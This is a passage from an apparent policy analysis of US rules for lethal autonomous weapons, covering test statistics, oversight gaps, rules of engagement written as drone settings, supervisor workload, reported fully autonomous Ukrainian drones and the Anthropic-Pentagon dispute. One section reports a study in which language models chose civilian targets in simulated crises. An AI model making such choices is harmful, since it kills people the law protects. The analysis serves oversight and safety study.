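Section 1061 of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* requires the defence secretary to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of issuing such a waiver. The notice must describe the weapon and give the reason for the waiver and its expected duration. It must be unclassified, though it may have a classified annex. Congress gets no power to block the waiver, and the military could launch many munitions before the notice is due. According to the Congressional Research Service, the secretary must also notify the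 committees within 30 days of any change to the directive, and report to them yearly through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

### What clean trials can show

The directive sets no maximum failure rate. It requires "sufficient confidence" in a weapon and calls for reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels". It states that this does not mean removing all risk by never attacking anything. Someone therefore has to turn "acceptable" into a number. Suppose the army chooses fewer than one wrongful engagement per 1,000 launches, the rate in the earlier example of 10,000 drones. Testers fly the munition over a range with a mix of lorries, tractors and mock launchers, and count a flight as clean if the munition attacks nothing it should not.

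If the true failure rate is *p* and the flights are independent, the chance that *n* flights are all clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The higher the failure rate, the less likely a long clean run becomes. Testers commonly rule out any rate that would produce such a run less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that remains is the 95% upper bound, which they find by solving

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

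To show with 95% confidence that a system fails on fewer than 0.1% of flights, testers need about 3,000 flights without a failure. That number is 3 divided by 0.001, and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3.

| Clean trials | Highest failure rate not ruled out | Wrongful engagements at that rate in 10,000 launches |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% | About 1,000 |
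| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

Testers therefore cannot tell from 30 flights without a failure whether a weapon is excellent or disastrous. If one flight fails, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate becomes about 4.7/*n*, where *n* is the number of flights, so testers need roughly 4,700 flights to show that the rate is no higher than 1 in 1,000. If engineers then fix the fault, those flights tested a version of the software that the army will not use.

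The upper bound on the failure rate holds only for conditions like those on the test range. Suppose the testers spread 3,000 clean flights evenly over five kinds of terrain, four kinds of weather, and radio links that are either clear or jammed. That makes 40 combinations with 75 flights each. The bound for fog over woodland with a jammed link is then 3/75, or 4%. Showing 0.1% for every combination would take 120,000 clean flights, and the result still wouldn't apply to snow unless snow was one of the kinds of weather tested.

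Flights on the same range in the same week are also not independent, because the munition encounters the same lorries in the same light. If *ρ* is again the correlation between any two failures, *n* flights carry about as much information as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.01, 3,000 flights are equivalent to about 97 independent ones, and the bound rises from 0.1% to about 3%. Even a million such flights would be equivalent to no more than 100 independent ones, so testers would learn much more by moving to another range in another season with different vehicles.

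Simulation is a cheaper way to run many trials, and the directive encourages it for retesting software. A simulator might run 120,000 flights overnight, but its designers decide how a lorry under trees looks, and they may have left out whatever confuses the real camera, so live flights are still needed to check the simulator. Earlier evidence can also reduce the number of trials. If a previous version with the same camera has performed well for years, a tester can reasonably ask for fewer new flights. How many fewer depends on how similar the two versions are, which is a matter of judgement.

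This arithmetic covers only chance failures, not deliberate attempts to fool the munition. The directive requires tests against adversaries who adapt and use realistic countermeasures, so some testers have to play the enemy. If they fail to fool the munition, the army knows only that those people did not find a weakness in the time they had.

### Updates and learning after approval

Suppose the munition passes and the army fields it. Two months later, crews report that it fails to detect launchers under camouflage nets, so the company retrains the recognition network on new images. The new version finds the launchers, but it may now also mistake haystacks under tarpaulins for launchers. The 3,000 clean flights can't rule this out because they tested the old version.

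Under the directive, a modified weapon must go through both senior reviews again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change enough to fall outside the original approval. After smaller changes, the weapon needs only "appropriate" testing to confirm that critical safety features still work, with extra tests for each new "operating state". This approach suits conventional software, in which an engineer can list states such as searching and attacking. But retraining a neural network can change what the munition identifies as a launcher without changing that list. The directive leaves officials to decide whether such a change is big enough to require a new review.

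A weapon that keeps learning in the field is even harder to certify. The Congressional Research Service reads the directive as requiring new tests whenever machine learning changes a system's operating state. If the munition changed every week and each version needed 3,000 trials, testers would have to run 156,000 trials a year. They could run many of these trials by replaying recorded images to each new version. A simpler policy is to lock the software in the field, send new images back to the developers and release a tested update every few months. But an enemy who changes camouflage every few weeks would stay ahead of the updates.

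The directive requires officials to confirm, before a weapon is fielded, that engineers can reprogramme it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. This is sensible, since a fault that nobody can fix would ground the whole fleet. But the same ability lets a hurried team send a new fault to every munition at once.

Good records reduce this danger without slowing the work much. Pentagon guidance that took effect on 8 September 2026 requires software teams to record the AI models, versions and main datasets they use to generate or test code, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Teams must treat AI-generated code as unverified, and a person must approve any AI-generated change to a safety-critical function. That rule covers code written by AI, but a retrained recognition network could change the munition's behaviour without anyone rewriting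 code.

### Who does the checking

All these checks need staff. The Pentagon's operational test office approves test plans for the largest programmes and sets standards for collecting data after fielding. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered it to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior executive, about half its previous size. Testing will continue because the military services run most tests themselves. But a service that wants a weapon quickly is not the best judge of its own tests, and fewer people outside the services can now judge whether those tests were realistic.

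The most detailed recent evidence on how the Pentagon oversees its AI comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, examines "responsible AI", the Pentagon's term for its approach to making AI safe and trustworthy. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that GAO surveyed 10 parts of the department between June and August 2025 and asked each about one AI project. The projects covered include automatic target recognition. The department had counted 378 AI projects by February 2026, and officials thought the true number was higher.

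Seven of the 10 respondents said someone would continuously monitor the system's output after deployment, and three did not know. Four said that none of their project's requirements matched the department's six responsible-AI tenets, which include oversight and testing. Six had identified risks in operational use and four had not. Reviews are meant to find risks, so the four that found none may deserve more concern than the six that found some.

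GAO's survey of 10 selected projects is evidence that these gaps exist, but GAO cautions that it cannot show how common they are across the department. Some projects were at an early stage, when a team might not yet have planned its monitoring. Some results were good, since nine of the 10 had set up oversight bodies or begun to do so.

The Pentagon division that supports responsible AI had filled three of its 10 authorised posts by February 2026, and officials did not expect to fill the rest during a reorganisation, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). The department had left 29 of the 64 tasks in its 2022 plan for responsible AI unfinished. A council meant to help its branches solve shared problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and officials from four branches said more collaboration could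 have eased difficulties they had in that period. A shortage of money is unlikely to explain the vacancies, because seven salaries are trivial beside the Pentagon's budget request for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group.

Alissa Czyz, who directed the GAO review, points out in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) that the tenets come from a memo, not a formal instruction, so they are not strict rules. For autonomous weapons, however, Directive 3000.09 makes the 2022 plan part of the approval process. Officials who review a weapon must verify that its AI is consistent with the plan, even though nearly half of the plan's tasks are unfinished. The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and address the staff shortage, but had done neither by 22 October.

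### The rewrite ordered in June 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) set a 90-day deadline for rewriting the directive, and that deadline expired on 3 September. The memorandum also orders a yearly review of the directive. It does not make clear whether the new version should be looser or stricter. It calls for "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI, but also for rigorous testing and for systems that people can monitor and correct. It also calls for standard methods of testing national security AI within 120 days, and for contracts that prevent companies from materially modifying a military AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. Such a clause would make a weapon's certificate more reliable, because the manufacturer could not quietly replace the tested software.

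A week after the memorandum, Senator Gallego sent Hegseth six questions and asked for answers by 26 June. He wanted to know how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, including incidents that result from the recommendations of decision-support systems. He also asked whether the Pentagon had told allies about autonomous weapons on their territory, and whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group had its own staff to analyse civilian harm. The Pentagon had already cut such staff elsewhere.

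Three months after the deadline, no revised directive appears to be public. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or it may have issued a new version without publishing it, as it did with its targeting guidance in April. It would have to tell the defence committees about a new version, but not the public. People outside the government therefore cannot tell whether the directive has changed, or how.

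Widening the list of exemptions might have the largest effect of any edit. If the new text exempted munitions that hunt only military vehicles, the Pentagon would notify Congress once about the change to the directive. The army could then field one such munition after another without a senior review, so there would be no waivers to report. Congress would learn about these munitions mainly from the yearly report.

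A revision could also make the rules stricter. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a Pentagon statement that under Directive 3000.09 "a human operator has always been in the loop". The 2023 text does not require this. It calls for appropriate human judgement and sets out how a weapon that needs no operator after activation can be approved. If the new version required a human in the loop, the munition would violate Pentagon policy.

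### The case for speed

Reviews can delay a weapon that works, and soldiers can die while they wait for it. Hegseth argued in January 2026 that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the impacts of imperfect alignment". He applied this claim to military AI in general, but it is most convincing for defences against drones. A base under weekly drone attack needs interceptors now, and an interceptor that fires at a drone is less likely to kill a bystander than a munition that hunts vehicles on the ground, though it can still hit friendly aircraft, as Patriot missiles did.

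A Pentagon memo from autumn 2026 applies this reasoning to counter-drone weapons. Hegseth issued a corrected copy on 10 November (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). According to the department's announcement, carried by The St. Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, officials must treat delay as an operational risk. This extends the term to include harm that a working weapon would have prevented, which is reasonable because both kinds of harm kill people.

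Under the announced policy, lawyers will generally have 10 days to review a counter-drone weapon once they have the necessary information. The services will not repeat a safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. Officials should reuse earlier test data for comparable weapons, and may grant interim or conditional approval when tests indicate that the risk is low or manageable. An official who refuses a request must record the reason and send it to a central task force. The announcement mentions no similar requirement for approvals.

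More testing is worth the delay if it would save more lives than the system would save in the meantime. If three more months of tests have a 10% chance of exposing a fault that would otherwise kill 50 people, they save five lives on average. An interceptor that would save one life a month would save three in that time, so the army should wait. If it would save two a month, it would save six, and the army should field it now. People who disagree about how soon to field a weapon often disagree about these estimates, and the Pentagon has published none of them for any particular weapon.

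With interim approval, the army could send the first 50 interceptors to the bases under the heaviest attack, where they would save the most lives, and continue testing before it bought thousands. Any fault they shared could then affect only 50 interceptors. This works only if someone monitors those 50 and withdraws the approval if they perform badly. Three of GAO's 10 respondents did not know whether anyone would monitor their systems.

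Safety and legal reviews cause only part of the delay. Steckler's Carnegie study found that many bottlenecks hold back the US military's adoption of AI. Supervised weapons that defend bases against drones are already exempt from the directive's senior review, so that review cannot be delaying them. The counter-drone memo lists four obstacles: weapons safety review, legal review, permission to connect to military networks (which can take months), and permission to use radio frequencies. The network check matters somewhat for safety because it should make a weapon harder to hack. Allocating frequencies has much less to do with whether an interceptor fires at the wrong aircraft, so the Pentagon could speed that up at little risk.

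## Rules of engagement written in advance

After a weapon passes its reviews, soldiers still need rules of engagement for when they may fire it, which they apply to whatever is in front of them. An autonomous weapon system carries its rules from launch, so someone has to write them before anyone knows what the weapon will find.

### Rules for soldiers

In the United States, the defence secretary approves standing rules of engagement for all operations abroad. The Joint Chiefs of Staff instruction that contains them makes commanders at every level responsible for setting rules for their own missions. Those rules must comply with the law of war and with the rules of more senior commanders. Much of the instruction is secret, but *Rules of Engagement* (2020), a chapter in a US military law handbook, summarises the public parts.

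Rules of engagement can be stricter than the law. A government may put a lawful target off limits to avoid escalating a war or losing foreign support. The *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009) notes that some countries tolerate less incidental harm to civilians than the law allows. Such limits are policy, so a government can loosen them. Hegseth has complained of "stupid rules of engagement", according to Common Dreams' *As Hegseth Touts Autonomous Warfare Command, Human Rights Expert Pushes Civilian Protections*.

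Limits on a mission do not restrict a unit's self-defence. A US commander always has the right and duty to defend the unit against a hostile act, such as an attack, or demonstrated hostile intent, meaning a threat of imminent force. If the authorities have declared a force hostile, soldiers may attack its members without waiting for a hostile act. Even then, they may not attack anyone who is surrendering or out of action through wounds or sickness.

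Rules of engagement often require positive identification as well, meaning reasonable certainty that a target is a legitimate military one. Air defence crews also work under a weapons control status:

- **Weapons free:** crews may fire at anything they have not positively identified as friendly.
- **Weapons tight:** crews may fire only at targets they have positively identified as hostile.
- **Weapons hold:** crews may fire only in self-defence or on a specific order.

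In U.S. Air Force doctrine, the area air defence commander can delegate the authority to set this status down to the tactical level. The choice between free and tight determines whether crews may fire at an aircraft that nobody can identify. All three settings allow self-defence. That was the Patriot crew's reason for firing at the British Tornado in 2003, so a stricter status alone would not have forbidden the shot.

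Nobody can load these rules into a drone as written, because "hostile intent" and "reasonable certainty" call for judgement, while a drone's software compares measurements with thresholds. A programmer might replace positive identification with a score of at least 0.95 from the recognition software, but the earlier experiment with static and wavy lines showed that such software can give a high score to a wrong answer.

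An autonomous drone's rules of engagement should also list what it may attack and forbid everything else. US commanders may generally use any available weapon or tactic unless someone has restricted it. That default works for people because a soldier who meets something unexpected can stop and ask. A drone with the same default would be permitted to attack in any situation its programmers overlooked.

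Self-defence is simpler for a drone than for a soldier. An army can leave it out of the drone's instructions and accept the loss of the machine, unless the drone's job is to protect people nearby.

Cole and colleagues separate rules of engagement from missions and tactical instructions, but a drone's mission file combines all three. An officer who enlarges the search area for tactical reasons therefore also changes where the drone may kill, perhaps without a lawyer noticing.

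### An order for 50 drones

Suppose a commander writes: "At 06:00, launch 50 one-way drones. Destroy enemy armoured vehicles between the river and the railway until 06:30." No operator selects particular vehicles, so the drones are autonomous, and someone has to turn the order into settings.

| Limit | Words in the order | Setting in each drone |
|---|---|---|
| Target type | "Enemy armoured vehicles" | Attack only objects that score at least 0.95 as a tank or armoured carrier |
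| Area | "Between the river and the railway" | Stay inside a box of 4 km by 3 km |
| Time window | "Until 06:30" | Disarm at 06:30 |
| Number of engagements | None | One per drone, so 50 at most |
| Abort conditions | None | Break off on an operator's order, or if the camera detects a person within 30 metres of the target |
| Lost radio link | None | After 60 seconds without a signal, fly to an empty field and disarm |

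The commander's words do not cover half of these settings, so a staff officer or an engineer has to choose them, and may decide who lives in cases the commander never considered.

**Target type.** Suppose the box contains 10 enemy armoured vehicles and 200 lorries, tractors and cars. If the software recognises 90% of the armoured vehicles and mistakes 1% of the others for armour, it will find, on average, nine correct targets and two wrong ones. A higher threshold might reduce these rates to 60% and 0.1%, which gives six correct targets and 0.2 wrong ones. Setting the threshold is much like choosing between weapons free and weapons tight, except that the choice may be hidden in a configuration file. The word "enemy" is even harder to translate, because Russia and Ukraine both use Soviet-designed tanks, so recognising the model does not establish whose tank it is. This order relies on the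 area limit instead, and assumes that no friendly tank is in the box.

A drone that loses satellite navigation has to estimate its position. If it may attack only inside a 4 km by 3 km box and its estimate could be wrong by 300 metres, the programmers must move every edge inwards by 300 metres to keep the attacks inside the original box. That leaves 3.4 km by 2.4 km, about a third less area to search.

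**Time window.** A car travelling at 40 km/h covers 20 km in a 30-minute window, so civilians up to 20 km away by road at 06:00 could be beside a tank by 06:30. A 10-minute window would cut that distance to less than 7 km. The relevant period starts when someone last looked at the area. If the latest reconnaissance pictures are from 05:30, the drones will be relying on hour-old information by the end of their search.

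**Number of engagements.** Fifty drones are far too many for 10 vehicles. After the drones have destroyed the nine armoured vehicles that the software can recognise, any further "armoured vehicle" it finds will be a wreck or a mistake. A cap of 15 engagements for the whole group would help, but the drones would have to share data on what they had hit, and jamming could prevent that. Launching fewer drones is the dependable way to cap the total.

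**Abort conditions and lost links.** An operator can call off an attack only while the drone can receive the order. If drones disarm when they lose the link, an enemy with a jammer can stop the whole attack, but if they carry on, nobody can recall them, as in the Zaporizhzhia strike. Under one compromise, a drone that loses its link may finish attacking a vehicle it is already tracking but may not look for another.

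The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of war, recommended limits of this kind to governments in 2021. It called for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can sufficiently predict or that are used to target people. It recommended limiting other autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, and limiting the duration, area and scale of their use. It also suggested using them only where civilians are absent, with a person able to supervise them and switch them off in time.

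The order targets tanks, which are military by nature, and sets a time and a place. But it would fall outside the ICRC's limits if the area included a village or a busy road, or if the drones were allowed to continue without a radio link.

### Cases the order misses

At 06:10 a tank crew hears the drones, climbs out and raises its hands. Soldiers would have to spare them, but the recognition software still detects a tank. The 30-metre rule might save the crew if the camera can distinguish them from the hull. But the rule would also protect any tank with infantry walking beside it, and an enemy who learned of it could post a soldier next to every tank. If the commander removed the rule for that reason, surrendering crews would lose its protection too.

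At 06:15 an armoured ambulance enters the box. Some military ambulances have the same hull as troop carriers, so software trained to recognise hull shapes may classify the ambulance as a target. A thermal camera may not show a red cross painted on the ambulance's side. Engineers can add images of marked ambulances to the training data, but the law protects an ambulance even when mud covers the emblem.

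At 06:20 a family stops its car behind a tank blocking the road, which was empty when the commander approved the attack. Under the abort rule, the drone checks for people in the open, so it may miss people inside a car or in the house that another tank has parked beside. An operator watching live video might understand the scene and call off the drone, but only if the link works and the operator isn't watching 49 other drones.

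Engineers could write a new rule for each of these cases, but they would still have to think of the captured tank that friendly soldiers are driving home and the wreck that children are climbing on. Each exception they add also gives the enemy something to imitate.

### Judging harm before launch

The ambulance is mainly a problem of recognition, and better cameras and software might solve it. The family in the car also raises a question of proportionality. The law of war forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage the attacker expects. Lives and military advantage have no common unit, and the advantage can change within minutes. Destroying a tank that is leading an assault on a town may bring a large advantage. If the assault has collapsed by 06:25 and the tank is withdrawing, destroying it may bring much less, though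 it looks the same on the drone's camera.

The law also requires constant care to spare civilians. Attackers must do what is feasible to verify a target and choose less harmful means, and must cancel an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. People can notice these problems only if they are monitoring the attack. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* (2026) argues that AI relies on preset metrics where the law requires reasoning about context, and that a fully autonomous weapon may never respond to an unexpected civilian as well as a person would.

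Carswell writes in *Converting treaties into tactics on military operations* that treaty law does not translate easily into coherent rules of engagement, even for human soldiers. Carswell was the ICRC's senior delegate to the American and Canadian armed forces.

A commander can avoid some of the weighing of civilian harm against military advantage by adopting a stricter rule than the law requires, as some countries already do for their soldiers. A drone that may attack only when it detects no civilians nearby does not have to make that comparison. The army gives up some lawful targets, and civilians whom the sensors miss remain in danger. This seems the most promising approach for autonomous weapons because engineers can test how often a camera misses a person, but they cannot measure on a test range whether harm is "excessive".

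Commanders already make such judgements in advance, which gives defenders of autonomous weapons a good reply to the claim that it cannot be done. An officer who launches a cruise missile at a headquarters has to judge the likely harm before launch and may not know who enters the building during the flight. The Sanremo handbook has rules for land mines and for unobserved artillery fire. The Lieber Institute describes naval mines, torpedoes and cruise missiles as older forms of autonomous weapon.

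The reply shows that a lawful attack does not always need a human decision in its last seconds. But the officer with the cruise missile has judged one known building and its surroundings, while the commander of the 50 drones has to make a single judgement for up to 50 places without knowing where they will be. Mines are a closer comparison, because the person who lays one does not know who will set it off or when, and the law restricts them heavily. The 1997 Ottawa Convention bans anti-personnel mines for the countries that joined it, and anti-vehicle mines are lawful only under certain conditions.

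These precedents therefore support some autonomous attacks much better than others. A five-minute search of a patch of desert that the commander has just observed closely resembles a missile strike. A 30-minute search of farmland with roads and houses is harder to justify, even with the same drones and software.

### Software that interprets the law

Another approach is to have software check legal rules during the mission. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes registering each AI system to an identified legal person and attaching a machine-readable legal instrument to it. Software would evaluate this instrument under the law then in force whenever the system acted, and the responsible person could revoke the system's authority. The proposal covers autonomous weapons and includes treating a mission plan as such an instrument. The paper presents a design and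 lists empirical validation among the open questions.

The proposal distinguishes fixed clauses from clauses that software has to interpret. For the 50 drones, a fixed clause could check whether a target is inside the box, as the drone's own settings already do. The registry would add a record of who authorised the mission and under what rules. A clause about excessive harm would still need interpretation, and a language model is an obvious candidate to do it.

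The available test results for language models are discouraging, though old. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated crises set in three regions, with language models making decisions over several turns. All three models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1, broke the rule of distinction by choosing civilian targets, at rates from 16.7% to 66.7%.

| | Gemini 2.5 | Llama 3.1 |
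|---|---|---|
| Civilian strikes chosen per simulation | 0.90 | 3.47 |
| Average score for simulated civilian casualties | 17.6 | 28.4 |

The models also accepted more harm as the crises went on. The average casualty score rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. A fixed limit doesn't rise as the conflict escalates, but it can't adjust when the situation changes, for example when a family arrives.

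Drinkall tested publicly available models and does not claim to predict how systems adapted for military use would behave. Much stronger models have since replaced these three, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current ones. The nearly fourfold difference in civilian strikes between Llama and Gemini is more useful, because it suggests that an army choosing a model is also choosing how much civilian harm to risk, and should test the exact version it plans to use in this way. The simulations involved strategic decisions, so they do not show how well a model would judge a camera image from a drone.

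### Ten quadcopters near Bakhmut

In June 2026, New Scientist reported that Ukraine had tested drones with almost none of these limits. According to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), ten quadcopters flew towards the front line near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and two Russian soldiers died. The journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the test near Chasiv Yar, west of Bakhmut, in about mid-2024. In what the developers called "Terminator mode", the drones cut their communications link, searched for targets with onboard AI and attacked without human approval.

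If the accounts are accurate, the instruction was broader than "weapons free", which excludes targets a crew has identified as friendly. The accounts mention no limit on target type and no way to call the drones back. The main limits were apparently where the drones flew, how long their batteries lasted and how many there were. An order to destroy everything also makes no exception for wounded or surrendering soldiers. Using drones this way would fall under the ban the ICRC wants on autonomous weapons that target people.

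The claim comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* describes Kokhanovskyy as a technology supplier and says Kokhanovskyy made the claim at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy. Kokhanovskyy knows the technology firsthand, but has a commercial interest in its reputation and wants Ukraine to relax its rules. The Ukrainian government has not confirmed the test.

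Ukraine officially says it does not field systems that select and engage targets without human involvement. It prohibits AI in the final stage of an attack and has supported UN resolutions on the role of humans in the use of force. A single trial may not count as fielding a system, so the test does not necessarily contradict the first claim. But the test would be hard to reconcile with the ban on AI in the final stage if that ban was already in force in 2024. Operation Spiderweb, in which drones reportedly could detonate by themselves, raises a similar doubt about how Ukraine applies its rules.

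Kokhanovskyy is now developing a battery of 64 autonomous interceptor drones that requires a human only at the last step. That arrangement fits Ukraine's current policy.

### Limits set by a supplier

The company that supplies the software may also set limits on its use before a commander writes an order. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, had a usage policy for the Pentagon that barred lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept these two, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

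Anthropic argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake could cause. It also argued that lawmakers had not anticipated what AI makes possible when they wrote existing surveillance law. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it needed one without Anthropic's limits.

The Pentagon held that the government, not a company, decides how the military fights within the law. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power" over operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said Anthropic had told the Pentagon to call in real time if it wanted an exception. Michael also warned that the company could disable or alter its model during a military operation.

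Both sides had a serious argument. A supplier may know better than a commander how its model fails. But a commander cannot depend on software that needs a company's permission during a battle, and voters cannot remove the company's executives.

The court record weakens the Pentagon's claim about sabotage. Anthropic cannot access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and cannot see how the military uses it. The usage policy was therefore a weak limit, because unlike a boundary programmed into a drone, it was a contractual promise that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce.

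On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would designate the company a supply chain risk, and the Pentagon formally did so on 3 March. A few days before the announcement, Hegseth had threatened either to make this designation or to invoke the Defense Production Act, which would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security and compelled it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

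Anthropic challenged the measures in two courts. The California court ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech and denied it due process. It also found that Anthropic did not meet the statute's definition of a supply chain risk, which concerns sabotage or subversion by an "adversary".

On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic under a different law. That law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority counted training Claude to refuse certain tasks as manipulation, even without a bad motive. The judges wrote that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon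 Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

The two courts can both be right about "supply chain risk", because the statutes define it differently. They disagree more directly about what caused the dispute. The California court found that the government was punishing criticism, while the appeals court found that it was responding to Anthropic's refusal to accept a contract term. The dissenting appeals judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, warned that the majority's reading would let the government exclude any contractor that enforced lawful restrictions in good faith.

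The appeals ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in Pentagon work. The ruling could also discourage other suppliers from building limits into their products. National Law Review suggests that even the ability to push software updates might count as a risk under the ruling. By the same reasoning, a drone maker whose drones would not attack outside a set area might be excluded if the Pentagon objected to the restriction.

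Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raises no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court does not appear to have announced a decision yet.

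## What human supervisors can and cannot do

Some situations, such as a family stopping its car behind a tank, will fall outside whatever limits a commander or supplier sets in advance. Armed forces count on people to catch these cases during the mission. Whether they can do so depends on what they see, how long they have and how many machines they are watching.

### Approve, veto or review

Human-machine teaming means people and autonomous systems share one task. Its three main forms in strikes correspond to a human in, on and out of the loop.

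| | Approving each engagement | Watching with a veto | Setting a mission, then reviewing results |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the person sees | One proposed target, usually with an image, a location and a score | A map of many machines, with alerts | Reconnaissance pictures before launch, damage pictures and logs afterwards |
| Time to decide | Until the target moves or the chance passes | From the alert to the shot, often seconds | Perhaps hours before launch, none during the attack |
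| What the person can stop | That engagement | Any engagement the person notices in time, if the radio link works | The next launch |
| If the person does nothing | The weapon holds fire | The weapon fires | The weapon fires |

Overload therefore has opposite effects under approval and veto. When operators who must approve each engagement fall behind, some enemy vehicles escape, whereas under a veto the weapon attacks targets that nobody has examined, and a moment's inattention could kill someone.

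Neither role guarantees that a person can intervene. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) points out that supervisors may not understand the system, be able to follow every step or act quickly enough. It gives the example of security software that wrongly flags an unarmed person as a threat. A guard checks the video, sees no weapon and takes no action against the person. If the same software controls an autonomous weapon beyond radio range, nobody can correct the error.

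The guard has the video to check, but many supervisors see only what the software has selected. In *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a study of drone swarms in disaster response, Longo (2026) notes that systems filter, score and prioritise information before operators see it. If the lorry loaded with pipes appears on a screen as a small thermal image labelled "rocket launcher, 0.97", the reviewer has to spot the mistake in the same image that misled the software. A wider view, a second sensor or the previous hour of video would help more than extra time with that image.

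### How many machines one person can supervise

Engineers estimate a supervisor's capacity with a measure called fan-out, the number of similar machines that one person can operate at once:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a machine can run unattended before its performance becomes unacceptable. Interaction time is how long a person needs to attend to it. Fan-out is the number of machines one person can handle. If each drone can fly alone for nine minutes and then needs one minute of attention, the fan-out is 9 ÷ 1 + 1 = 10. After attending to the first drone, the operator has nine minutes to attend to nine others before the first needs attention again.

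Measured limits on how many robots one person can usefully control are often close to ten. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) cites earlier findings that one operator can command eight to twelve robots. In simulated searches described in *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014), the benefit of adding robots began to level off at about eight, though the researchers expected this number to depend heavily on the task.

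*FleetScape* (2026) timed people supervising inspection drones. They needed about 51 seconds to replan a drone's route, 38 seconds to take manual control after a collision warning or loss of GPS, and five seconds to relaunch a recharged drone. Each drone needed one of these actions about every 263 seconds. These times imply that one person could supervise roughly nine to 12 drones, depending on how often each action is needed.

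Fan-out is based on averages and assumes that machines need attention one after another. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimated that ten robots would take up between 8.5% and 31% of one operator's time, depending on the task, but warned that such averages do not limit how many alerts can arrive at once or how long they may wait. In the ten-drone example, each drone needs attention 10% of the time. If the calls come at random, two or more drones need the operator at once about 26% of the time, even before a backlog forms. The operator can usually leave a drone that needs a new route for a minute, but has to respond immediately to one that is about to attack the wrong vehicle.

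### When approvals queue up

Target approval can be modeled as a queue. If software proposes 40 targets a minute and each takes 20 seconds to review, reviewing them takes 800 seconds of work every minute. One person can do only 60 seconds of work in that time, so the army needs at least 14 reviewers (800 ÷ 60 ≈ 13.3) to keep up.

Fourteen reviewers would be busy 95% of the time, with little spare capacity for a burst of proposals. If proposals arrive at random and review times vary widely around 20 seconds, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of about 24 seconds before anyone looks at a target. Two more reviewers would cut the average wait to about three seconds.

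If the army has only five reviewers, they can handle 15 proposals a minute, and after ten minutes 250 targets are waiting. If the weapons were allowed to attack unless a reviewer vetoed the target within a short deadline, they would attack those 250 targets without review. To keep up, the five reviewers could spend only 7.5 seconds on each target. A commander who sets the staffing and the pace therefore also sets, in effect, the length of the review.

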